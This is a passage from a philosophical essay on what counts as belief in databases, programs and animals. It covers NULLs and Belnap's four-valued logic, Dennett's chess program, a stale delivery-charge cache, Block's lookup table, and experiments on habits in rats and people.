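| Value inapplicable | A field asks for the serial number of Carl's pacemaker, and he has no pacemaker | In the world, since there is no such number |
| Borderline case | A form asks whether Carl is bald, and his hair is thin | In how the word applies to the world, on most views |
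| Possible lack of a truth value | A form asks whether Carl has stopped smoking, and he never smoked | In the world, on some views |

In the first two situations, the clinic could fill the gap by asking Carl. A system with an empty field for his age may at least represent that he has an age, while a system with no field for allergies represents nothing about them. In the third situation, Carl could not give a number, but he could tell the clinic that he has no pacemaker. If the clinic used the same NULL for "no pacemaker" and "number not recorded", a doctor could not tell from the NULL whether it was safe to put Carl in a strong magnetic field.

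Even if the clinic knew everything about Carl, including the number and length of his hairs, it might still be unclear whether "bald" applied to him. Supervaluation, a popular account of vague words, considers all the reasonable places to draw a line between bald and not bald, rather than possible ages. If Carl is bald on some of these lines and not on others, "Carl is bald" is neither true nor false, but "Carl is either bald or not bald" is true on all of them.

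The calculation is the same as for his age, but it means something different. Exactly one of the 121 possible ages is Carl's, so the claim that he is 40 is already true or false, and supervaluation describes only what the record settles. None of the reasonable lines is *the* line between bald and not bald. This is a problem for supervaluation as an account of vagueness. If Carl loses his hair one strand at a time, then on every reasonable line there is one hair whose loss made him bald, but which hair it is depends on the line. The theory therefore counts it as true that there was such a hair, though not true of any particular hair that it was the one. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, avoid this problem by holding that there is a sharp line and that nobody can know where it is. If they are right, borderline cases are cases of ignorance after all, but ignorance that a better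 record could not remove.

The fifth situation is just as controversial. "Carl has stopped smoking" presupposes that he used to smoke. Peter Strawson held that when a presupposition like this fails, the question of whether the claim is true or false does not arise. On Bertrand Russell's earlier approach, such a claim can be false because part of what it says is false. "Carl will break his hip in 2045" raises a different problem, which Aristotle discussed using the example of a sea battle that may or may not happen tomorrow. If the future is open, perhaps nothing yet makes the claim true or false, and even a complete record of everything that has happened so far would not contain the answer. Other philosophers think that the claim is already true or false and that people will find out which in 2045. A database designer can avoid taking a side in either dispute by using a mark that means "we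 don't know" instead of one that means "no truth value".

### No record and conflicting records

Many databases avoid NULL in a simpler way, by treating whatever is not recorded as false. Reiter named this the closed-world assumption in 1978. It works well for an airline's list of flights, because the airline decides which flights exist and lists all of them. If the list shows no direct flight from Oslo to Lima, a customer can conclude that the airline has none, and the airline need not record every pair of cities it does not connect.

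Assuming that whatever a database doesn't record is false is much less reasonable for a clinic. If Carl's record lists no allergy to penicillin, he may not have one, or nobody may have asked. The assumption can also lead to a contradiction. If Carl's age field is empty, the clinic has not recorded that he is 0, 1, or any other age up to 120. Treating all 121 claims as false would imply that he has no age, although the clinic knows he has one.

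Some programming languages allow both kinds of "not". *Implementing Belnap-Logical Conflation and Implication Operators in Answer Set Programming* (Han, 2020) describes one with default negation, which holds when a program cannot derive a claim, and classical negation, which holds when the program can derive that the claim is false. A rule to give penicillin to patients with no known allergy uses default negation. A rule to give it only to patients who have tested negative for the allergy uses classical negation, and under that rule Carl would not get penicillin merely because his records have a gap.

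A database can also contain too much information. Suppose one laboratory reports that Carl has type O blood and another reports that he does not. In classical logic, anything follows from these two reports. The first implies that either Carl is type O or Bea has diabetes. Together with the second, this implies that Bea has diabetes. *Multiple-valued Logics* notes that people do not reason like this when they hear conflicting reports and would not want a computer to.

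Nuel Belnap proposed a remedy in the 1970s. He imagined a computer that answers questions using what various people have told it, and he gave each claim one of four values: told true only, told false only, told both, and told neither. "Carl is type O" gets the value "both", and "Bea has diabetes" gets "neither". Belnap's rules count "Carl is type O or Bea has diabetes" as told true, because someone has told the computer that Carl is type O. But the computer no longer infers that Bea has diabetes. That inference would require ruling out that Carl is type O, and the report that he isn't does not cancel the report that he is.

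*Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (2025) explains that Belnap also ranked the four values in two ways. One order goes from false to true, and the other from less information to more. In the second order, "neither" is at the bottom and "both" is at the top, with "true only" and "false only" in between. When the second laboratory reports on Carl, the claim that he is type O moves from "true only" to "both". The computer then has more information, but there is less reason to treat the claim as true.

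Belnap's values describe what someone has told the computer, not the state of Carl's blood, which can't both be and not be type O. This explains why "Carl is 40 or not 40" has the value "neither" when nobody has told the computer anything about his age, just as it is unknown in Kleene's scheme. The claim is true whatever Carl's age, but "neither" correctly records that nobody has reported on either half of it. The interpretation can also affect the logic, since the value follows different rules when Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, interprets it as "not known yet" instead of "neither true nor false".

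In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) built a version of Belnap's computer that gets its information from a language model. They ask the model separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. On two sets of factual questions, this scored about 6 percentage points higher than asking once, although the system declined to answer when the model both verified and refuted a claim, or did neither. They also tested the system on 228 statements about the safety of medicines and 712 more that followed from them. It found 92 contradictions, some of which revealed serious errors, such as the conclusion that opioids are not addictive. The contradictions did not spread to the other statements.

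The answer "neither" can easily cover different situations. In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered America. Allen and colleagues describe this as incompleteness in the model's knowledge. But a historian who knew every relevant date might give the same answer, since the difficulty is partly about what counts as discovering a place where people already live.

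### Having no belief, suspending judgment and believing there is no answer

People can be in at least three different states when they neither believe nor disbelieve something. Suppose three people are asked whether Carl is bald. Dana has never heard of Carl, so before the question she lacked a belief about it. Erik has seen one blurred photograph, has considered the question and is suspending judgment until he sees a better one. Farah has examined Carl's head in good light and concluded that he is a borderline case. She has a belief about the matter itself, which is that it is indeterminate whether Carl is bald.

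In *A Classicist's Note on Two-, Three-, and Four-Valued Logic*, Fulda makes part of this distinction while defending the traditional view that every proposition is either true or false. Fulda uses two values to describe reality, three for knowledge of it and four for beliefs about it. One of the four is "not believed to be either true or false", which Fulda separates from "believed not to be either true or false". Someone who accepts the traditional view can agree that people are often in the first state and still think that anyone in the second is mistaken.

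However, the first state covers both Dana and Erik, who also differ from each other. Jane Friedman has argued that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right, not just the absence of belief and disbelief, because people who have never considered a question have not suspended judgment about it. Erik's attitude also affects what he does. He will look at a better photograph if offered one, and he will avoid relying on either answer in the meantime.

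An empty field is at most like Dana's state. If a program stored the mark "insufficient evidence", held back any decision that depended on the answer, and reopened the question when new evidence arrived, it would have something like Erik's attitude. Storing a probability of 0.5 would not be enough for Erik's state or Farah's. A gambler can be exactly 50% confident that a coin under a cup landed heads, while being certain that the matter is settled and not wanting to investigate further.

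A system that stores the value "indeterminate" is not necessarily in Farah's state, because programmers and laboratories use that word loosely. When a laboratory marks a blood test "indeterminate", it usually means that the result was unclear and the staff should test again. That is Erik's state, or a request for someone else to be in it. The value also has to pass McDermott's test. If someone renamed it G0036, the way the system used it would have to show that it was about a lack of fact and not a lack of evidence.

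To believe that it is indeterminate whether Carl is bald, a system would first need to represent the claim that he is bald separately from its evidence for or against it. Otherwise it could not distinguish being unable to tell whether he is bald from there being no fact to discover. It would also need to act on that distinction. It should stop requesting photographs, because it does not expect them to help. If two nurses disagreed about whether Carl was bald, it should not conclude that one of them must have misjudged his hair. If a form required a yes or no, it should treat the answer as a choice about how to use the word "bald" and apply the same choice to other patients with similar hair. For the same reason, a probe that sorts a language model's internal activity into "true", "false" and "neither" would have to separate ignorance from indeterminacy before anyone could credit the model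 with a belief like Farah's.

To believe that there is no definite answer to whether Carl is bald, the system would also have to be capable of being wrong about it. Suppose the form comes from an insurer whose rules count a patient as bald if he has lost at least half his hair, and Carl has lost two thirds. The question on that form has a definite answer, so the belief is false. A system that really had the belief would give it up after reading the insurer's rules, even though it had learned nothing new about Carl's hair.

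## A chess program that brings its queen out early

The clinic's information about Carl's blood is stored in a field that can be looked up, but people also ascribe beliefs to programs when there is no such field. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) recalls the designer of a chess program saying of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Bringing the queen out too soon lets the opponent attack it with less valuable pieces and gain ground while it retreats. The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early", although it contained many explicit representations of other things.

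Dennett used the example against Fodor in "A Cure for the Common Code?", his review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975). He took Fodor to hold that believing something requires an explicit formula for it in the head. His other counterexample was the belief that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, which his readers had held for years without ever thinking about it. Fodor's defenders can reply, as they do about the number of planets, that people store other beliefs from which this one quickly follows. This reply doesn't work for the chess program, because nothing it stores has to imply that queens should come out early.

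### Explicit, implicit and tacit information

Dennett later named these differences in "Styles of Mental Representation". As Spitzer (2016) explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, an explicit representation is a physical item that a system stores, interprets and uses. A chess program's record of the white queen's position is explicit. A system implicitly represents whatever its explicit representations logically imply. A complete list of the pieces on the board may imply that White is a pawn ahead, even if the program never counts the pawns. Tacit information is built into the way the system works. It disposes the system to behave in certain ways, but the system never looks it up. The rival program's preference for early queen moves is tacit.

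Dennett's example of tacit information is a pocket calculator, which answers 4 when someone enters 2 + 2. It stores neither this sum nor the rules of addition. Engineers designed its circuits to behave as the rules require. Spitzer argues that the circuits still represent how to add, because they carry information about adding and have the function of doing so. But a heart has the function of pumping, and few people would say that it represents how to pump. It is also hard to see how the circuits could misrepresent anything. A faulty calculator adds badly and may display a false answer, but this doesn't make its circuits a false statement about addition.

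Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a program could come to play like Dennett's. He first points out that the program's text doesn't show every representation the system will have, because the system can construct new ones while it runs. In a case he sets aside as boring, a rule makes the system, in certain circumstances, adopt the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early, the system will often have the explicit goal of bringing out the queen, although no line of code mentions that goal.

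In a more interesting case, the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. This should keep the queen back, but the programmer designed the test for acceptable moves for later in the game, and it favours aggressive ones. Few opening moves by pawns or knights are aggressive enough to pass, so the program keeps turning to the queen. Alternatively, the program might be poor at controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins says that in that case the goal of bringing the queen out early really belongs to the opponent.

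The designer's remark would fit both programs equally well in games against strong players. Against weak players, the program with poor tactics might keep its queen back, while the aggressive one would still bring it out. Someone who knew only that the program "thinks it should get its queen out early" could not predict this difference.

### Achilles and the tortoise

A programmer could make the preference explicit by storing the rule "bring the queen out early" in memory. Something in the program would still have to apply the rule, and storing a further rule about how to apply it would only postpone the problem. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), showed why. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple argument about a triangle:

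- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. Achilles therefore asks it to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C, which Achilles writes in his notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then E, which adds D to the list of premises. When the narrator of *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts 1,001 steps so far and expects several million more.

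Rapaport (2010) taught his students the usual moral, that rules of inference cannot be premises. He also passed on a doubt from a 1974 paper by William Wisdom about what it means to accept "A implies B" as a premise at all. The doubt is fair, since someone who accepts both A and "A implies B" but never concludes B has arguably not accepted the implication. If so, accepting an implication partly consists in being disposed to make the inference, which supports the moral. Computers avoid the regress in the same way. *Representation in classical computational theories* describes a system that finds "P" and "if P then Q" in its memory and writes "Q". It needs no further sentence to do this, because it is built to respond to symbols of that form.

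Fodor answered Dennett along these lines in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He accepted that some of the rules a system follows may be built in, but insisted that it must explicitly represent the data on which the rules operate. The chess program never consults a rule about queens, so it need not represent one. But it does have to represent the positions of the pieces, including possible later positions, because it works out its moves from them.

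This reply protects Fodor's theory, but it implies that the designer's remark was not literally true. Cummins agrees that the program lacks the belief. He thinks that even if the program contained the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", executing it would not be believing it, just as a rubber band that stretches does not believe "if pulled, then stretch". To count as a belief, a state must represent something, be available as a premise in reasoning and be open to evidence. The program's record of the board comes close to meeting these conditions, particularly if the program can learn, but its preference for queen moves does not. If the program lost a hundred games because of its queen, it would play the next one the same way, and the preference would not lead it to expect an opponent's queen to come out early.

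### A delivery charge from an old tariff

Dennett's program had no item that stood for its supposed belief. Some programs do contain such an item, but use it in only one way. For example, programs often save the result of a calculation to avoid repeating it. Programmers call the saved result a cached value, a term that researchers on animal learning have borrowed. An online shop might calculate its delivery charges like this:

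```
def delivery_charge(kg):
    if kg not in cache:
        cache[kg] = base + rate * kg
    return cache[kg]
```

The function first checks whether the cache has a charge for this weight. If not, it calculates one and stores it. Either way, it returns the stored charge.

On Monday, the tariff is £3 plus £2 per kilogram. One customer asks about a 4 kg parcel, so the function works out 3 + 2 × 4 and stores £11. Another asks about 6 kg, and it stores £15. Overnight, the shop raises the rate to £2.50 per kilogram, but nobody clears the cache. On Tuesday, three customers order parcels:

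| Parcel | In the cache | Correct under the new tariff | What the customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | £11 | £13 | £11 |
| 5 kg | nothing | £15.50 | £15.50 |
| 6 kg | £15 | £18 | £15 |

The 6 kg parcel now costs less to send than the 5 kg one. Programmers call the old entries stale. They can prevent the problem by deleting entries after a fixed time, clearing the cache whenever the tariff changes, or storing the tariff's version number with each charge.

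The program might have a false belief about the charge for 4 kg, an outdated record of it, or only a disposition to return £11. It has more than a disposition, because a particular item in memory causes it to return £11. If someone deletes the entry for 4 kg, the function will calculate £13 the next time. So the program probably does have a state with a content, which was the first of the four questions.

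What fixes that content is less obvious. If it depends on how the entry was produced, the entry may mean that 4 kg costs £11 under Monday's tariff, which is still true on Tuesday. A log of old quotations could contain the same two numbers without being wrong. But a cache is meant to supply what a new calculation would give, and the checkout treats the entry as today's charge. On an account like Millikan's, in which content depends on how the rest of the system uses a state, the entry is false. This seems the better reading. If the cache also stored the tariff's version number, the entry would mean that 4 kg costs £11 under that particular tariff, and the code would stop using it when a new tariff arrived. In both cases the content is derived, since programmers gave the cache its job.

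On this reading, the entry can also be wrong. If it differs from the tariff, the mistake is in the cache, because the shop decides what to charge and the cache is supposed to match that decision.

The entry does worst on the fourth question, whether it combines with other states to guide inference and action. The checkout only adds the £11 to the price of the goods. The new rate is in the same memory and implies a charge of £13, but nothing compares the two. A shopkeeper who believed that 4 kg cost £11 could notice the conflict after reading the new tariff, or begin to wonder when a heavier parcel was cheaper. So the entry is best described as an outdated record with false content.

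A programmer could remove the record and write "if the weight is 4, return 11" directly into the function. Cummins thinks there is "all the difference in the world" between a rule that a program can consult and one that it merely executes. Here the difference seems small, because neither version makes the charge available for any other purpose. His example of appliance repair shows more clearly what both versions lack. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and infers that it makes sense to check the plug. An expert system just follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". The novice is slower, but could use the same belief to unplug a blender so that a child can't start it.

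### Stich's two tests

People also have states that carry information but have only a narrow role. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls such a state subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief, when it helps to cause beliefs without being one. He describes experiments in which Béla Julesz showed each of a person's eyes a pattern of random black and white dots. The two patterns were identical except that Julesz had shifted one section of dots sideways in one of them. People saw that section in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift, but could not say why. Something in their visual systems must have registered the shift, yet it seems wrong to say they believed the dots had shifted.

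Stich gives two reasons. First, people normally have conscious access to their beliefs and can report them if asked, whereas nobody in these experiments could report the shift. Second, beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken if English has a certain grammatical rule. If you also believe that English has the rule, you will probably conclude that he is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in the mechanism that lets you understand speech, you won't draw this conclusion, even though you use the rule every day.

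The cached charge fails both tests. The program could print the contents of its cache, which is a kind of report, but there is no reason to think that anything in the shop's software is aware of them. The test of awareness therefore doesn't distinguish the cache from anything else in the program, including the tariff. The test of inference is more informative, because programs vary greatly in how widely they use what they store. The program uses the charge only to calculate one total, but it might also use the tariff in the shop's accounts, its sales forecasts and its advice about splitting large orders.

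In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich (1983) adds the weaker condition that a stored sentence must affect behaviour to be a belief, though this is far from sufficient. He imagines a tiny screen in someone's head that displays exactly the sentences they believe. If a surgeon could remove the screen without affecting what the person thought or did, the sentences would be only a by-product of the person's beliefs. The cached charge meets the condition, because deleting it changes what customers pay.

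Gareth Evans proposed another requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* they can think about, and that *a* is G, for any other property G they have an idea of. For example, someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is bald can also think that Harry is happy and that John is bald.

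The cache meets this requirement only because it deals with a single property, the charge for sending a parcel. It can pair any weight with any charge, so it could store £11 for 5 kg as easily as for 4 kg. But it can't store anything else about a 4 kg parcel. If another part of the program records that bicycle couriers cannot carry more than 5 kg, the cache can't combine that fact with the charges. The instruction "if the weight is 4, return 11" doesn't meet the requirement even in this limited way, because it has no separate parts that the program could recombine.

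Stich's two tests might not always agree, so it matters which takes priority. Smithies (2019), in a blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that awareness does. He points out that holding contradictory beliefs is irrational, but holding a belief that contradicts something stored in one's language system is not. He then imagines a stored grammatical rule that leads someone to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although they are not disposed to judge the rule true when they consider it. Smithies thinks that drawing this conclusion would be irrational, so the stored rule is not a belief. But this assumes that what a person would consciously judge determines what it is rational for them to infer. Someone who gave priority to inference could say that the person believes the rule and is wrong about what they believe.

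If Smithies is right, improving the shop's software could turn the cached charge into a belief only if it also made the system conscious. If inference is the right test for belief, connecting the charge to more of the program might eventually be enough.

### Block's lookup table

So far, we could distinguish the cache from a believer because it returned wrong answers. A table that was always right would be harder to distinguish. Ned Block described one in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). His imaginary machine stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour that anyone could type. When a person types the first sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. It can go on like this for an hour without giving a foolish answer, but Block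 thought it had the intelligence of a toaster because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

Clearing the cache would not expose this machine. If someone told it that the shop had raised its rates, it would look up a conversation containing that announcement and give the new charge from then on. Its table contains whole conversations, including every one in which it is told that an earlier answer is out of date.

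This is a problem for anyone who thinks the right behaviour is enough for belief. Dennett imagines a woman called Mary and a robot called Ruth whose internal processes match Mary's perfectly. He adds another robot, Sally, whose program is equivalent to Ruth's but works differently inside. If Mary believes something, he says, then so do Ruth and Sally, because we can predict what all three will do by ascribing the belief to them. The same argument seems to imply that Sally would have the belief even if her program were a table like Block's. Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism can avoid this conclusion because it also counts private inferences and feelings, which the table doesn't produce.

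Dennett could reply that nobody could build such a table. If a person always has 1,000 sensible things to say, then in a conversation of 30 exchanges the machine would need 1,000³⁰ entries, or 10⁹⁰, for its last reply alone. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that conversed this well would have to store information in parts and recombine them. Dennett accepts that a system's behaviour limits what structure it can have, and remarks that we could not think if our brains were "as homogeneous as jelly". Good behaviour across many subjects is therefore strong evidence of a suitable internal organisation. But Block's example suggests that the organisation matters in its own right, since otherwise it would make no difference whether the table was possible. The example doesn't show which kind of organisation is needed.

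### Whether a narrow belief is still a belief

Some philosophers prefer to count these isolated states as beliefs of a narrow kind. McCarthy, who attributed three beliefs to a thermostat, would probably not have objected to attributing one to the shop's program about the charge for 4 kg. Gilbert Harman reached a similar view about people in *Thought* (1973). He argued that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the eyes. The perceiver uses these stimulations in inference as people use beliefs, so there is some reason to call them beliefs too.

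Stich agrees that perception may well involve inference, but concludes that inference is not restricted to beliefs. He also asks what the stimulations would be beliefs about. Harman doesn't want to say that ordinary people have beliefs about their retinas, so he suggests that the content might be impossible to put into words. Stich thinks Harman thereby concedes that these states differ from ordinary beliefs. The content of the cached charge is easier to put into words, since "4 kg costs £11" expresses it fairly well. But anyone who ascribes that belief to the program will expect it to do many things it can't do.

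*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* challenges this contrast by arguing that the states people can put into words are less sophisticated than philosophers suppose, and that non-verbal states are more so. On this view, neither kind fully meets the criteria for belief, which include sensitivity to evidence and integration with other states, so both are equally good candidates. This is a serious point about people, who often fail to notice that two of their beliefs conflict. It gives much less support to counting what the cache stores as belief, because the shop's program has no means of connecting the old charge with the new tariff, whereas a shopkeeper could connect them but might fail to.

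Part of this disagreement is about how to use a word. Stich thinks there is also a factual question about whether awareness and wide use in inference go together for some underlying reason. He suspects they do but admits he has no argument for it. If most states had both or neither, the word "belief" could mark a real boundary. If researchers instead found every combination, with many states used in five ways or fifty, it would make more sense to say how widely a system can use a piece of information than to insist that it either believes it or doesn't.

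We can test this in a program without settling anything about consciousness. The shop's programmers could announce the new tariff in an email, let a customer complain that heavier parcels are cheaper, or ask the system to plan the cheapest way to send 10 kg. If the stored charge for 4 kg changed in response to the email or the complaint, and the system used that charge in its plan, the case for calling it a belief would be much stronger. As written, the program would leave the entry at £11 after the email and the complaint, and it has no code for making the plan.

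## Habits that persist against what is known

Psychologists have given rats much the same test that the shop's delivery program failed. They change a fact that an animal's behaviour was based on, make sure the animal learns about the change, and see whether it acts differently.

In the usual outcome devaluation experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. The experimenters then take the lever away, let the rat eat some pellets and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. After a few rounds, the rat avoids the pellets. The experimenters then give the lever back and count how often the rat presses it. They deliver no food during this test, so the rat can't learn from pressing that the lever now brings something it dislikes. If it presses less, it must be combining two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing produces pellets, and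 that the pellets are disgusting.

Any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that delivers nothing, so the experimenters need a comparison group. These rats get the same pellets and injections, but at separate times, so they don't connect the two. In 1982 the psychologist C. D. Adams made this comparison after two amounts of training. Some rats earned 100 pellets by pressing and others earned 500, and half of each group then acquired the aversion. After 100 pellets, the rats with the aversion pressed much less than the comparison rats, but after 500 they pressed about as often. In "Actions and Habits" (1985), Anthony Dickinson described the less trained rats' pressing as goal-directed and the more trained rats' pressing as a habit.

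*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* gives evidence that habitual rats keep pressing a lever for pellets they have learned to dislike. The rats had received amphetamine before training, which makes habits form sooner. After devaluation, they pressed the lever as much as the comparison rats did but went to the food tray less often, which suggests that they no longer valued the pellets.

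### A cached value and a planner

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain such results by proposing that the brain has two ways to work out what an action is worth. Caching stores a single number for each action in each situation, which estimates how much reward the action will eventually bring. Tree search stores a model of what leads to what and uses it to work out an action's value when the animal has to choose, as a chess player does when thinking through possible moves and replies.

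The simplest rule for updating a cached value is:

`Q_new = Q_old + a(r - Q_old)`

Q is the cached value of an action, r is the reward that just followed it, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The rule moves the cached value part of the way towards the latest reward. Daw and colleagues use a more complicated version that also tracks how uncertain each value is, but the simple one is enough to show why a habit persists.

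Suppose a pellet is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and the cached value of pressing starts at 0. After the first pellet, the value is 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. After the second, it is 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36, and after twenty it is 0.99. A planner instead multiplies the chance that pressing produces a pellet, which is 1, by whatever a pellet is worth now. Suppose also that grooming is always worth 0.1, and that the rat does whichever has the higher value. The pellets then become worthless:

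| Stage | Cached value of pressing | Planner's value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 rewarded presses | 0.99 | 1 |
| After the pellets have made the rat ill | 0.99 | 0 |
| After 1 press in the test without food | 0.79 | 0 |
| After 5 presses | 0.32 | 0 |
| After 11 presses | 0.08 | 0 |

A rat that relied on the planner would groom from the start of the test, while one that relied on the cache would press eleven times first. The illness left the cached value at 0.99 because the rule changes that value only when the rat presses and an outcome follows. During the test the value falls because no food arrives, and it would fall the same way for a comparison rat that still liked pellets. This is why the two groups behave alike after long training.

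The rule also implies that the habit should fade faster if pressing produces the pellets again. If a sickening pellet counts as −1, the cached value drops to 0.59, then 0.27, then 0.02, so the rat stops after three presses instead of eleven. When the experimenters resumed the pellets for the rats that had received amphetamine, those with the aversion pressed less, but those that had also received eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, pressed as much as before.

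Caching can be useful even to an animal that can plan, because planning takes effort and each further step can introduce errors. Caching needs more experience, because it takes several attempts for a reward to change the numbers stored for the earlier steps that led to it, but afterwards the rat only has to look up a number. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain uses whichever system is less uncertain about the action in question. Early in training, this is the planner. Later, the cache controls the lever press, which is two steps from the food, while the planner still controls going to the tray, which is one step away. This would explain the rats that pressed the lever but avoided the tray.

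In the simulations, the planner also kept control when two actions led to two different foods, because the rat had less experience of each action. Real rats do remain sensitive to devaluation in such tasks, even after long training. The model was meant to fit results like these, so they are only moderate evidence for it. Brain damage provides better evidence that there are two systems. Rats with damage to one region, the dorsolateral striatum, remain goal-directed after long training, whereas rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex act out of habit after only moderate training.

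If a rat does have a cached value, that value is a reasonable candidate for a state with false content. The rest of the system uses it as an estimate of reward, so it means roughly that pressing here will bring a lot of reward, which is untrue after devaluation. But the value contains no information about pellets, so nothing the rat learns about pellets can contradict it. Dickinson's older account explains a habit as a direct link between the sight of the lever and the act of pressing. With no stored value, there is even less that could be false. On that account, the habit is more like the chess program's tendency to move its queen early than like the shop's stored delivery charge.

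### Five attempts to give people a habit

Psychologists have found it hard to create habits in people in a laboratory. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, reported the first success. They trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, 16 of them for one day and 15 for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In a test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

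De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training:

| People | What they learned to do | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenters disconnected one electrode |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | They removed one earpiece |
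| 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | They announced a stock market crash that made some coins worthless |
| 64 | Press keys for M&Ms or corn chips | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses on average | People ate one snack until they had had enough |
| 51 | Press keys for M&Ms or popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses on average | People ate one snack until they had had enough |

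The last two experiments copied Tricomi's closely. In all five, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value, and extra training did not reliably change this. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode by 74% and their responses to the other signal by 2%. In the noise experiment, people who had 48 trials looked a little less flexible than those who had 4, but those who had 96 did not.

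Three days may not be long enough to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days, ranging from 18 to 254. They also describe an experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. The setting seems to have triggered the habit, and a laboratory is a new setting for almost everyone.

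Two later teams repeated Tricomi's experiment, one at several sites and the other in a brain scanner, as in the original. Both found that three days of training had no more effect than one, according to *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026). Most people in both training groups kept pressing for the snack they were supposed to be tired of, so the teams suggested that a single day had already given them a habit.

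Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that earned real money, and then announced that one of the two would now lose money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing. This group comprised 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days and 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. If one day were enough to create a strong habit, most people should have kept pressing, and more training should not have made them more flexible. But the announcement may have prompted people to stop and think, which would have helped them override any habit they had. The result is better evidence that the task measures habits badly than that people hadn't formed any.

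Habits are easier to detect when people have to respond quickly. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people learned two sets of responses and had to switch between them. Those with more practice were more strongly biased towards the practised responses when they answered within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely disappeared after two and a half to three seconds. So practice probably does strengthen a response in people, who can then override it if they have a couple of seconds. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* also reports a task in which habits depend on the amount of training. But Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that a test in which responding starts to prevent the reward detected habits no better than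 devaluation did.

It is also uncertain whether human habits are cached values of the kind in Daw's model. Researchers can use a separate decision task to estimate how much a person relies on planning and how much on caching. In three studies that de Wit and colleagues discuss, people who planned more adjusted better to devaluation, but their reliance on caching did not predict how well they adjusted.

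### A visitor on a glass walkway

People can also react in ways that conflict with what they know, even if they have never practised the reaction. The philosopher Tamar Gendler discusses visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a walkway with a glass floor high above the canyon. A visitor who steps onto it is sure it will hold her, or she would have stayed off. Yet she trembles and wants to go back.

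In "Alief and Belief" (2008), Gendler calls the state behind this reaction an alief. It combines a representation of the long drop, a feeling of fear and an urge to retreat. The sight of the drop sets off all three together, whatever the visitor believes. Gendler gives another example from a trip on which she had left her wallet at home. She borrowed cash from a friend and, while explaining that she didn't have her wallet, searched her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

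She also uses experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. People watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide", a poison. They knew both contained sugar, but were less willing to drink sugar water made from the bottle labeled "sodium cyanide". Rozin later found a similar reluctance when the label said the contents were *not* poison.

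According to Gendler, beliefs change with the evidence and aliefs with habits. Visitors to the walkway seem to fit this. The Christian Science Monitor's *At Grand Canyon skywalk, controversial twist on eco-tourism* reported that many felt vertigo during their first steps, but that some jumped up and down once they were comfortable. They had presumably heard nothing new about the glass's safety in the meantime. But each safe step is also a little more evidence that the glass will hold, so someone who thought the fear was a belief could explain the change too.

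### Whether the fear responds to reasons

Eric Mandelbaum thinks such states are beliefs. In "Against Alief" (2013), he objects that Gendler's package seems to include the thought that the walkway isn't safe, which looks like a belief the visitor doesn't know she has. On his view, she has two contradictory beliefs, one conscious and one unconscious.

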